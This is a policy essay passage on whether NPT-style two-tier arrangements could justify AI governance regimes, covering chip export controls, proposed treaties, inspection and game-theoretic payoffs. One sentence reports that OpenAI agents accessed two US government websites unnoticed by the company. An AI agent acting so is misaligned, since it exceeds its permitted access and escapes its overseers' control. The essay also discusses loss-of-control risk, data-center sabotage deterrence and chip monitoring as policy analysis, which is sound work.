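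The United States has also offered partnerships. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) describes how Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework on AI within 48 hours in January 2026, and presents this as a success that decades of diplomacy had not achieved. States consent to such agreements, as they did not to the diffusion rule, but a government that needs American chips may not feel very free to refuse.

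Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the strictest version of this approach, a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI within a small group of American allies. The diffusion rule was milder because it allowed chip sales to the middle countries as well as the allies.

### Clubs that share the benefits

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed an arrangement closer to the NPT's exchange of restraint for technology. *Chips for Peace* takes as its model President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the creation of the IAEA. The United States and its democratic allies would make three commitments: to regulate their own frontier AI, to share its benefits with other states, and to stop non-members from undercutting the first two aims. Their control of the chip supply would let them enforce the third.

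The members would therefore accept duties before asking anything of others. A company in California would face safety rules, and Senegal might get useful AI systems without paying for a data center. But the members would decide when a non-member's AI program threatened their aims. Non-members would also depend on the members to define a fair share of the benefits. The NPT's promise of help with nuclear energy raised a similar problem.

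In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely more on fear than on benefits. They expect that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could upset the balance of power. Their answer is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, for instance with a cyberattack on its data centers. A state that expects this has a reason not to try.

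The strategy does not designate an upper class, but only states with the spies to discover a rival's project and the means to stop it could take part fully. Those states would be the upper class. China could plausibly threaten an American data center, but Ecuador could not and would have to trust the stronger states to keep one another in check with their threats.

Hendrycks and his co-authors combine this deterrence with nonproliferation aimed at "rogue actors" who might use AI to hack vital systems or design viruses. This aim is narrower than that of Article II of the NPT, which binds Ireland and Mexico as firmly as any state that might misuse a bomb. Keeping chips from terrorists means checking who buys them, so ordinary customers in many countries would face some of the same controls. The strategy also tells states to become more competitive in AI, which tends to favour those that already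 have chips and engineers.

### A ban that binds every member

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, fears that superintelligence could cause human extinction and wants nobody to build it for now. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Members could keep using existing AI systems.

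The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold above which the diffusion rule controlled model weights. Members would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than about 16 H100s in a facility open to monitoring. Its drafters call these figures guesses that need further study. They compare the details the draft leaves out to the NPT's safeguards, which each country negotiated with the IAEA after the treaty was written.

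The institute's proposal nevertheless differs from the NPT in applying the same ban to every party. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a version of its first article, under which "Each Party" must neither develop superintelligence nor allow anyone to develop it within its borders. No clause like the NPT's Article IX exempts states that were ahead on a certain date. The limits would restrict the United States and China most, because their projects are the most advanced. The proposal is close to the treaty that Trivedi wanted in 1967, under which both armed and unarmed states would have stopped making nuclear weapons.

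An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed one rule for everyone. Its main provision was a single ceiling on the computing power used to train any AI system. It borrowed principles from both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its idea of equality was closer to the latter's.

A treaty with equal rules for its members would still treat non-members differently. The same first article requires members to help, or at least not to obstruct, "reasonable measures" to prevent superintelligence in states that have not joined. India could refuse to join the NPT and build a bomb without violating it. A state that refused to join the superintelligence treaty would not be legally bound by it either, but the members would have agreed in advance to let one another stop that state from building superintelligence.

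The institute intends the ban to last until states can develop superintelligence without catastrophic risks. The members might disagree for decades about whether they had met this condition. But in the meantime, none of them would have a legal right to a superintelligence that the others lacked.

### The proposals of 2026

The newest proposals come largely from companies that would have to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, and Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though compliance would be hard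 to check.

The plan assumes that democracies will stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, changed the last step to cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China would accept limits on its AI development and still go without the best American chips. This is the part of the plan that most resembles a two-tier regime, although a state might accept it if it feared an uncontrolled AI more than it resented its rival.

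President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord places no obligations on other states and gives them no say in what the six companies build.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

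They would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score. The same minimum could apply in Texas and Shanghai, which makes the proposal equal in form, but it would affect only companies with enough chips to approach it.

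Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. They said that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but if laboratories agree on the limit among themselves, a government without a leading laboratory has no obvious way to take part. They had faced this difficulty in 2023, when they wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* with Ilya Sutskever. *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international inspection body like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. It said that people around the world should decide the limits on AI democratically, but admitted that OpenAI did not yet know how to arrange this.

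### How the terms compare

The table sets out the terms of the main arrangements. "Unstated" means that the proposal leaves the matter open.

| Arrangement | Who is in the upper class | What others give up | What others receive | How compliance is checked | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule | The United States and 18 allies | Chips above a cap, or all advanced chips | For middle countries, chips up to the cap and more by agreement | Licences, company reports and security rules | No end date; withdrawn after four months |
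| Chips for Peace | The United States and democratic allies | Freedom to undercut the members' safety rules | A share of the benefits of AI | National regulation and control of chip supply | No end date |
| Mutual sabotage with nonproliferation | In practice, states able to stop a rival's project | Bids for sole dominance; for rogue actors, dangerous AI | Less danger of dominance or misuse | Intelligence on rivals and controls on chips | No end date |
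| Ban on superintelligence | No member has special rights | Superintelligence and research towards it, for members too | Continued use of existing AI | Tracking of chips and inspection | When development becomes safe enough |
| Amodei's plan | In effect, democracies with leading companies | For China, the best American chips and some freedom to race | Lower risk; other benefits unstated | Evaluators inside companies; checks on China unresolved | No end date |
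| Altman and Brockman's limits | In effect, states with leading laboratories | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Limits loosen as safeguards and human abilities improve |

None of the AI arrangements that divide states has a clause like Article VI of the NPT, which requires the upper class to negotiate an end to its own advantage. The diffusion rule also had no equivalent of Article II, since the middle countries promised nothing. A critic could fairly say that the rule was imposed on them, but not that it extracted a promise and gave little in return. Such differences partly determine whether the defenses of the NPT could justify any of these arrangements.

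### The charge of apartheid and what other governments want

The charge of apartheid has so far played little part in the debate about AI and states. Ramil Garifullin used the phrase "AI apartheid" in October 2026 in *Garifullin's Manifesto Against AI Apartheid*, on his personal blog at a Russian cybersecurity site. He warns that AI will divide humanity into "the Select and the Proto-Idiots", but this is a division between people, whereas the nuclear charge is about a division between states. No government has adopted the phrase the way India adopted "atomic apartheid" at Geneva in 1967.

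Other critics make a similar complaint without using the word "apartheid". The Diplomatic Insight's *The Structural Exclusion of Global South from AI Governance* says that countries without their own chips and cloud computing take part in AI "on terms set entirely by others". Global Voices' *The AI divide* (2025) objects that the diffusion rule favoured the Global North and left Africa with limited access. The rule's list of exempt allies supports this objection, since it included no country in Africa, Latin America or southern Asia.

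Some of the strongest objections to the rule came from friends of the United States. The rule exempted ten members of the European Union and put the other seventeen in the capped group, and the European Commission said it was concerned. In *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Turkel mentions Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members, as well as critics who thought the system was unenforceable. Turkel wanted export controls to constrain adversaries, not allies. This objection is about where to draw the line between the two classes, so moving Estonia into the upper class would answer it but would not help Kenya.

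Poorer countries have mostly asked for the means to build and use AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China and sponsored by more than 140 countries, that called for help with AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries and for a non-discriminatory business environment. A year later the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China, India and South Africa, asked for the UN to be at the center of AI governance. China has its own reasons to oppose American controls, but meeting these requests would also help countries with no frontier laboratory.

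According to a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, most African Union members put development first, while the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN try to balance development with rules. The report groups India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as states that want to shape AI in line with their own sovereignty. These four are the most likely to resent a cap on chips, because they have the money or the industry to use more of them.

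The UN has tried to address safety and inequality together. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reports that a UN panel proposed a shared framework for responsible AI development in July 2026 because countries were adopting the technology at such different rates. Middle powers are also seeking a larger role. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that they increasingly see a need to cooperate and urges Britain to help them.

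Britain has since proposed the Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to pursue when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). It would call for human ability to intervene in advanced AI systems, incident reporting to governments, and independent safety checks. South Africa and the African Union belong to the G20, so African states would have some say in it. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the United States and China. If either stayed out, the plan could have little effect.

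None of these governments has offered to renounce the most capable AI in exchange for chips or shared benefits. In the 1960s, many states told the UN the conditions on which they would forgo nuclear weapons. Negotiators of a treaty that divided states over AI would have to start by asking for similar conditions, and Brazil or India might well answer that the leading countries should accept the same limits.

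## Which defenses would hold for a two-tier AI regime

Whether Brazil or India would be right to insist on equal limits depends partly on which defenses of the NPT also work for AI. Each defense relies on some fact about nuclear weapons that may have no equivalent for AI. For example, a country can have reactors without having bombs.

Researchers disagree about how much nuclear history can teach AI policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on this history and found that they regularly point to large differences between the two fields, such as the speed of AI progress and the leading role of private companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and its inspectors among the strongest precedents for AI commitments that states could enforce. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is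 the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has many more everyday uses than nuclear technology and needs no scarce material like enriched uranium. They add that AI's strategic value rises gradually with its quality, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, come closest to testing the NPT itself as a model. In their version, NPT+, a small club of states develops the technology, agrees on norms for using it and compensates the states it keeps out. They think this is the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent for a powerful military technology, though it may work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. None of these authors examines the defenses of the NPT one by one or ranks them.

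### Catastrophe and the number of developers

The argument from catastrophe assumes that danger rises with the number of nuclear states, and that the existing ones can keep their weapons without causing a catastrophe themselves. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is some evidence for the second assumption.

If the main danger of AI is misuse, having few developers should also be safer. A system that could help its user design a virus is less likely to reach a murderer if three countries have it than if thirty do. Emery-Xu and colleagues call a technology "destruction-dominant" if it can destroy on a large scale and there is no defense against it. If AI leads to such technologies, they think any AI regime will need some form of non-proliferation. But they warn that merely reducing access can do harm, because a state with few chips and a dangerous rival may skip safety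 work to keep up. This is a problem for caps like those in the American diffusion rule, which would have slowed the middle countries without stopping them.

The argument is weaker if the main danger is that developers lose control of their own systems. A finished warhead does nothing until somebody uses it or has an accident with it. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, many of AI's most severe dangers arise during development. The danger would then be greatest in the upper class, where people are building the most capable systems.

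Banning followers from developing AI reduces the risk much less if the leaders' systems are more dangerous. Suppose that over some period five leading developers each have a 2 percent chance of losing control of a system, and twenty followers with weaker systems each have a 0.1 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one loss of control is 1 − 0.98^5 × 0.999^20, or 11.4 percent. Banning all twenty followers lowers it only to 9.6 percent. If all twenty-five developers were equally dangerous, at 1 percent each, the same ban would lower the chance from 22 percent to 5 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but a defender of a two-tier regime has to believe that followers are at least about as dangerous as leaders.

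Recent events do not make the leaders in AI look especially safe. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, accessed the websites of two US government bodies without the company noticing. Under the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump that September, no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Nye's defense of nuclear inequality required the nuclear powers to take special care to reduce the risk. By that standard, the leading AI country has not yet earned a privileged position.

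Restricting AI development to a few countries could still be enough if those countries eventually had little reason to take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that this happened with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and retaliate, they gained little from another warhead, which helped them agree on limits. AI developers might similarly learn to build one class of systems that reliably do what their makers intend. If other designs were only slightly more capable, nobody would have much reason to build them. But if a riskier system always brought a large advantage, restricting the race to a few countries would only postpone the disaster.

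Researchers also disagree about whether it is dangerous for more countries to catch up. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that equal limits would keep more rivals level with one another. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, by contrast, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. A close competitor is less of a reason to rush if everyone has agreed to go slowly.

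People who fear AI most tend to want a ban for everyone. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) asks governments to forbid superintelligence altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes the same demand, on the grounds that nobody can be allowed to create it even once, including by accident. It contrasts this with the NPT, which contains a threat that already exists. Burns could tell the Geneva committee in 1967 that the nuclear powers would not give up weapons they had. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no state would have to give one up, and his excuse for unequal terms is weaker here.

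### A game with civilian benefits

The security defense is that states without the bomb gain most from stopping its spread. It depends on their giving up little else by abstaining, which is roughly true of nuclear weapons. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn note, and a country can have it without having the bomb. AI has much wider civilian uses.

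Verdier left civilian benefits out of the game between two rivals, but we can add them. Let b be the civilian value that a state gets by building advanced AI and forgoes by abstaining. With z = 5 and c = 2 as before, and b = 4, a state's payoffs are:

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State abstains** | 0 | −z = −5 |
| **State builds** | z − c + b = 7 | b − c = 2 |

Each state does better by 7 if it builds, whatever its rival does, so both build. Each then ends up with 2, whereas a treaty that stopped both would leave each with 0. In the nuclear game, building left each with −2, so a treaty that stopped both was worth 2 to each. Once b is greater than c, the rivals no longer face a prisoner's dilemma that a treaty could solve.

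The argument could still hold for AI if states expect enough harm from it. If each state expects harm h when both build, each gets b − c − h from building, and joint restraint is better if h is greater than b − c, which is 2 with these numbers. A government that expects AI to bring mainly better medicine and cheaper software will not believe the harm is that large. The argument for nuclear restraint did not depend on expecting harm, because both rivals saved money by abstaining even if h was zero.

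The upper class could also share the benefits. Suppose it gives abstaining states a share s of the civilian value b, so each gets sb without paying to build anything. Leaving h aside, restraint is then better than building if s exceeds 1 − c/b, which is one half in this example. With a share of three-quarters, each state gets 3 from restraint instead of 2 from building.

A smaller share also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose an exposed cheater loses its share and its rival builds in reply. If q is the chance of escaping detection, a cheater gets qz + b − c on average, while an honest state gets sb. With a share of three-quarters, a state does better by being honest only if q is below 20 percent, so inspectors must catch more than 80 percent of cheaters. In the nuclear game they had to catch more than 60 percent, which would be enough in the AI game only if abstaining states received the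 full civilian value. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the spread of AI to be harder to monitor than the spread of nuclear technology, with the possible exception of chips, so inspectors may have to catch a higher percentage of cheaters even though cheating is harder to detect.

Two works on AI agreements recommend sharing as an incentive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that security agreements often offer members clear benefits. In this game, sharing is more than an incentive, because without it any state that expects more value from AI than cost and danger is worse off under a treaty.

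Article IV of the NPT, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology, is the obvious model, but that promise was easier to keep than a similar one for AI would be. The nuclear facilities that are hard to classify as civilian or military are mostly plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Almost any advanced AI system is hard to classify, because the same model can write business software and find weaknesses in a power grid. Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes the idea of an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. If states could draw that line reliably, those in the lower class could keep most of the technology's benefits, but it is hard to see how they could draw it for a general-purpose system.

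Developers could share benefits more practically by keeping their models on their own computers and letting other countries use them over the internet. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest this for NPT+, and it could reach Senegal faster than a reactor could. But Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's New AI Action Plan Spells Trouble for the Global South* warns that a supplier can cut off access instantly. Most reactors, by contrast, can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside them. If a state with a three-quarters share thinks its access will last with probability p, it can expect 3p from abstaining and 2 from building. It should abstain only if p is above two-thirds, and a government that has quarrelled with Washington may not be that confident.

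Even generous sharing would do little for a state whose main rival is in the upper class. In the nuclear game, such a state's payoff is 3 lower if it abstains than if it builds. In the AI game, it gets −5 by abstaining and 2 by building, a difference of 7. A three-quarters share would reduce that difference to 4, which is still more than in the nuclear game. If China were in the upper class and India were not, India would have an even better reason to refuse to join than it had in 1968.

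### What an AI umbrella could protect against

When a nuclear umbrella works, it is because an attacker knows that the protector can retaliate and will probably know who attacked. An AI umbrella might be a similar promise to punish anyone who used AI against an ally, for instance to shut down its hospitals. It might also consist of systems that repair flaws in an ally's software before attackers find them.

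Threats of retaliation would protect against some dangers. Hatz reports that Baum and colleagues suggest rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if they threatened to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. The United States could make the same threat to protect a Japanese data center. But attackers can hide their identity by routing a cyberattack through other people's computers, and many attacks do too little damage to make a threat of war believable.

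Threats also work by influencing a decision to attack, and a developer that loses control of a system has made no such decision. Fear of punishment might make governments supervise their laboratories more carefully, but it cannot prevent a mistake that nobody foresees. If a laboratory in California lost control of a dangerous system, the United States would endanger the allies it protects as much as its enemies.

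Reassuring allies would be harder too. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group lets allies see how the United States would use its nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that cyber weapons get almost all their value from secrecy, so a protector that showed its allies such weapons would risk making them useless. Healey thought the Europeans needed far more convincing than the Russians, and an AI protector would have less evidence to show its allies.

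Defensive systems are a better form of protection, because they can help against criminals and accidents as well as hostile governments. But they do little against destruction-dominant technologies, which are the best reason for keeping AI in few hands. An AI umbrella would work best where the restriction is hardest to justify, because where good defenses exist, the protector could give them to its allies and there would be less need to restrict what the allies build.

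Ordinary alliances could partly reassure states in the lower tier of an AI regime. Emery-Xu and colleagues think smaller states accepted limits on their weapons partly because major powers offered them more security than they could get by arming alone. They think a two-tier AI regime may likewise need to offer security guarantees as well as economic help, to calm fears of falling behind. Japan already has such a guarantee, but Kenya does not, and the proposals for AI regimes would not give it one.

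### Whether a state could refuse

India could refuse to join the NPT and build a bomb anyway, which is the best evidence that joining was voluntary. For an AI regime, this defense depends on whether a state that disliked the terms could also stay out and build the restricted systems.

The concentration of chip suppliers makes this doubtful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met international safety standards. The agreement would need active support from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips have only one supplier. Countries also cannot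 protect themselves by stockpiling chips, because chips go out of date within a few years at most.

In the nuclear game, a state joins if the reward for joining and the penalty for refusing together outweigh the gain from arming alone. With AI, civilian benefits raise that gain from 3 to 7, so the upper class would have to offer more to get a state to join willingly. But if a state that refuses cannot buy chips at all, it cannot build AI and loses that gain, so it would join for almost any reward. Nuclear suppliers could penalize India for refusing, while chip suppliers might be able to stop a state that refuses from building at all.

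Belfield acknowledges that states would have an incentive to join the agreement "whether they initially agreed with it or not", to keep their access to chips. This resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power, because refusing would not bring back free trade in chips. Belfield replies that American export controls already restrict the world market, so an agreement would at least give excluded countries, including China, a way to regain access. This is a good reason to prefer the agreement to the present controls, but the chip suppliers created those controls themselves, and most countries would still be worse off than under free trade.

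Governments can also impose a regime that nobody else signs. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as one of the practical advantages of non-proliferation, since export restrictions don't need the consent of the countries they affect. But the defense from consent then fails, because a country under an export control has made no promise and so has nothing to withdraw from.

Countries could still feel forced to sign a treaty with equal terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let only members own advanced AI chips or carry out certain supervised work with AI, so a country that refused to sign would have to go without both. But a country that signed under this pressure would get the same terms as the United States and China.

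Horowitz and Kahn think chip suppliers have less power than this implies. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese companies to learn to make their own. Belfield thinks the smuggling is relatively small and an independent Chinese supply is years or decades away. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, countries can refuse more easily and their consent means more, but the regime also restrains fewer of them. A defender cannot claim both that the restriction works because countries can't get chips elsewhere and that every country was free to refuse.

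### Membership that a new regime would have to earn

Nearly every state belongs to the NPT, and most members seem to prefer it to having no treaty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses nuclear inspections as a model for AI, rates their legitimacy as adequate, largely because of this wide membership. It rates them worse on domination because states without nuclear weapons have little control over how others enforce the rules.

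An AI regime modelled on the NPT would not automatically have the NPT's members. Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025) cites a UN report that looked at a sample of AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were in all of them and 118 were in none. Vashistha (2026) objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Belfield thinks an AI inspection agency would probably begin with American allies and without China.

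Membership totals may also be weaker evidence of acceptance than they were for the NPT. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions instead of one. Indonesia, for example, might then join a body that shares AI research but stay out of one that limits chips. Its membership in the first would not show that it accepted the limits.

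The best time to win real support for a two-tier regime is before governments know who will gain from it. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people choose fair rules when they do not know what position they will have. A government that might win or lose an AI race has reason to want rules that protect the losers. As it grows more confident of winning, it will prefer rules that keep others out. The United States and China are probably confident already, but countries such as Britain, India and South Korea may be unsure enough to negotiate terms they could accept in either class.

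### A frontier that moves

Article IX of the NPT could use a past date to define the nuclear-weapon states because a bomb from 1966 still counts as a nuclear weapon. A list of the countries with the best AI systems on 1 January 2027 would not settle what other countries may build in 2030. An AI regime would have to bar those countries either from reaching a fixed level of capability or from coming too close to the leaders.

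A fixed level of capability becomes easier to reach as methods improve. If, for example, better methods halved the computing power needed for it every year, the amount would fall to about a thousandth in ten years. Horowitz and Kahn argue more generally that more efficient methods can partly replace chips, and that export controls give only a limited period before competitors catch up. The inequality between the two tiers might well be temporary, but only because it would have become impossible to enforce.

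A rule that kept the lower class a fixed time behind the upper class could last forever. With a two-year lag, Senegal would get in 2032 the systems California had in 2030, and in 2050 it would still be two years behind. Senegal would never leave the lower class, even though its systems would keep improving and each particular ban would end.

The gap might also become more important. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a leading developer may pull further ahead, because its AI helps it make new discoveries and its customers pay for more research. Even Horowitz and Kahn, who generally think AI's value rises gradually, allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. If so, a regime that expired in 2036 would free the lower class to compete only after it had lost the chance to catch up.

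Hatz describes a study by Boudreaux and colleagues of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that an AI plan that locks in one nation's lead will not look fair to its rivals either. In their account, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons.

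In one respect, though, a time limit would be more believable for AI than for nuclear weapons. The restriction could be meant to keep dangerous systems in few hands until developers learn to make them safe, and they could one day succeed. No technical discovery would make it safe for every country to have nuclear weapons.

### Terms that would make a limit believable

The most direct way to make the inequality temporary is to have the restrictions expire on a set date unless members renew them. NPT members had such a date in 1995 and gave it up for promises that nobody can enforce. For AI, a term of three or four years would be better than the NPT's twenty-five, and renewal could require a majority of the restricted states as well as a majority of all members.

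The restrictions might then lapse just when AI was most dangerous. To prevent this, the treaty could apply the same limit to everyone if members did not renew it. The other states could then end the leading states' privilege without endangering themselves. In 1995, by contrast, states unhappy with the nuclear powers could threaten them only by weakening a ban that protected the unhappy states too.

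Inspection should start with the upper tier, where a loss of control is most likely to begin. Belfield sets out measures that governments could introduce in stages. Companies would notify regulators before a large training run, data centers would accept audits, and independent testers would examine each system before its release. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips without seeing what the chips were computing. A slow answer would suggest that someone was using the chip for an undeclared training run.

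The regime would also need a body to act on what inspectors find. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) warns that nuclear-armed states and those with Security Council vetoes can shield themselves and their allies, and recommends that AI rules prevent this. An AI regime that sent violations to the Security Council would let the United States and China block action against their own laboratories. The inspection agency would also need protection from AI companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists capture by industry among the risks for any AI institution.

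Getting leading states to accept inspection would be the hardest part. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and its main signatories had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defenses began to look workable. NPT+ is easier to agree on partly because it exempts the leading states from inspection, but this exemption would leave the most dangerous laboratories uninspected.

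Emery-Xu and colleagues are more hopeful about inspecting companies, which have to obey the law in a way that states do not. Even countries with no leading AI company can fine one that does business there. This may no longer be possible if governments take over the most advanced work, which the authors expect them to try.

Published conditions for entry would give countries in the lower class a way into the upper one. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose certifying countries that meet minimum safety standards, and suggest that governments could restrict exports of specialised hardware to uncertified countries. If a certificate also admitted a country to the upper class, Brazil could qualify through its own conduct, which it can never do under Article IX of the NPT. Belfield's agreement is less reassuring, because its members "can reassess" a country that begins to comply but do not have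 to. An independent body should decide whether a country qualifies, by a deadline and using standards published in advance.

The same standards should apply to the countries already inside. A country that stopped inspecting its laboratories could lose its certificate, whereas Russia keeps its status as a nuclear-weapon state whatever it does. Revoking certificates would also help offset the danger that each new developer adds under open entry. If five developers each carry a 1 percent risk of losing control, a sixth raises the overall risk from 4.9 to 5.9 percent. Removing a careless member could lower the risk by more than that.

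### Ranking the defenses

The argument from catastrophe transfers best, because its central premise, that the technology could do irreversible harm, may fit advanced AI even better than it fits nuclear weapons. The security defense comes second, because it now fails for many states but governments could repair it by sharing the benefits. The time limit comes third, because the proposals that divide states into two tiers contain no believable time limit, though negotiators could write better terms than Article VI.

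Protection ranks fourth because existing alliances would defend some states against some attacks. Voluntary joining ranks fifth because the regime would need control over chips to be effective, and that control would make joining very hard to refuse. Membership ranks last for now because the regime does not exist and so has no members. It could move up if most countries helped write the terms.

The best objection to this ranking is that the top defense, the argument from catastrophe, does not really support having two classes. If building superintelligence could kill everyone, nobody should build it, including the United States. On this view, the argument's premise applies to AI but does not justify a two-tier regime, so the argument should rank below the security defense, which at least explains what the lower class would gain.

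A defender can answer that an equal ban cannot be achieved, so a small, well-inspected club is the safest arrangement available. Emery-Xu and colleagues' search for precedents gives this answer some support. The answer is enough to keep the argument from catastrophe ranked first among the defenses if the danger comes mainly from misuse, but the objection succeeds if it comes mainly from losing control. Kenya could reasonably give this answer and accept two classes because the leading states had refused equal limits, but those states cannot use their own refusal as an excuse.
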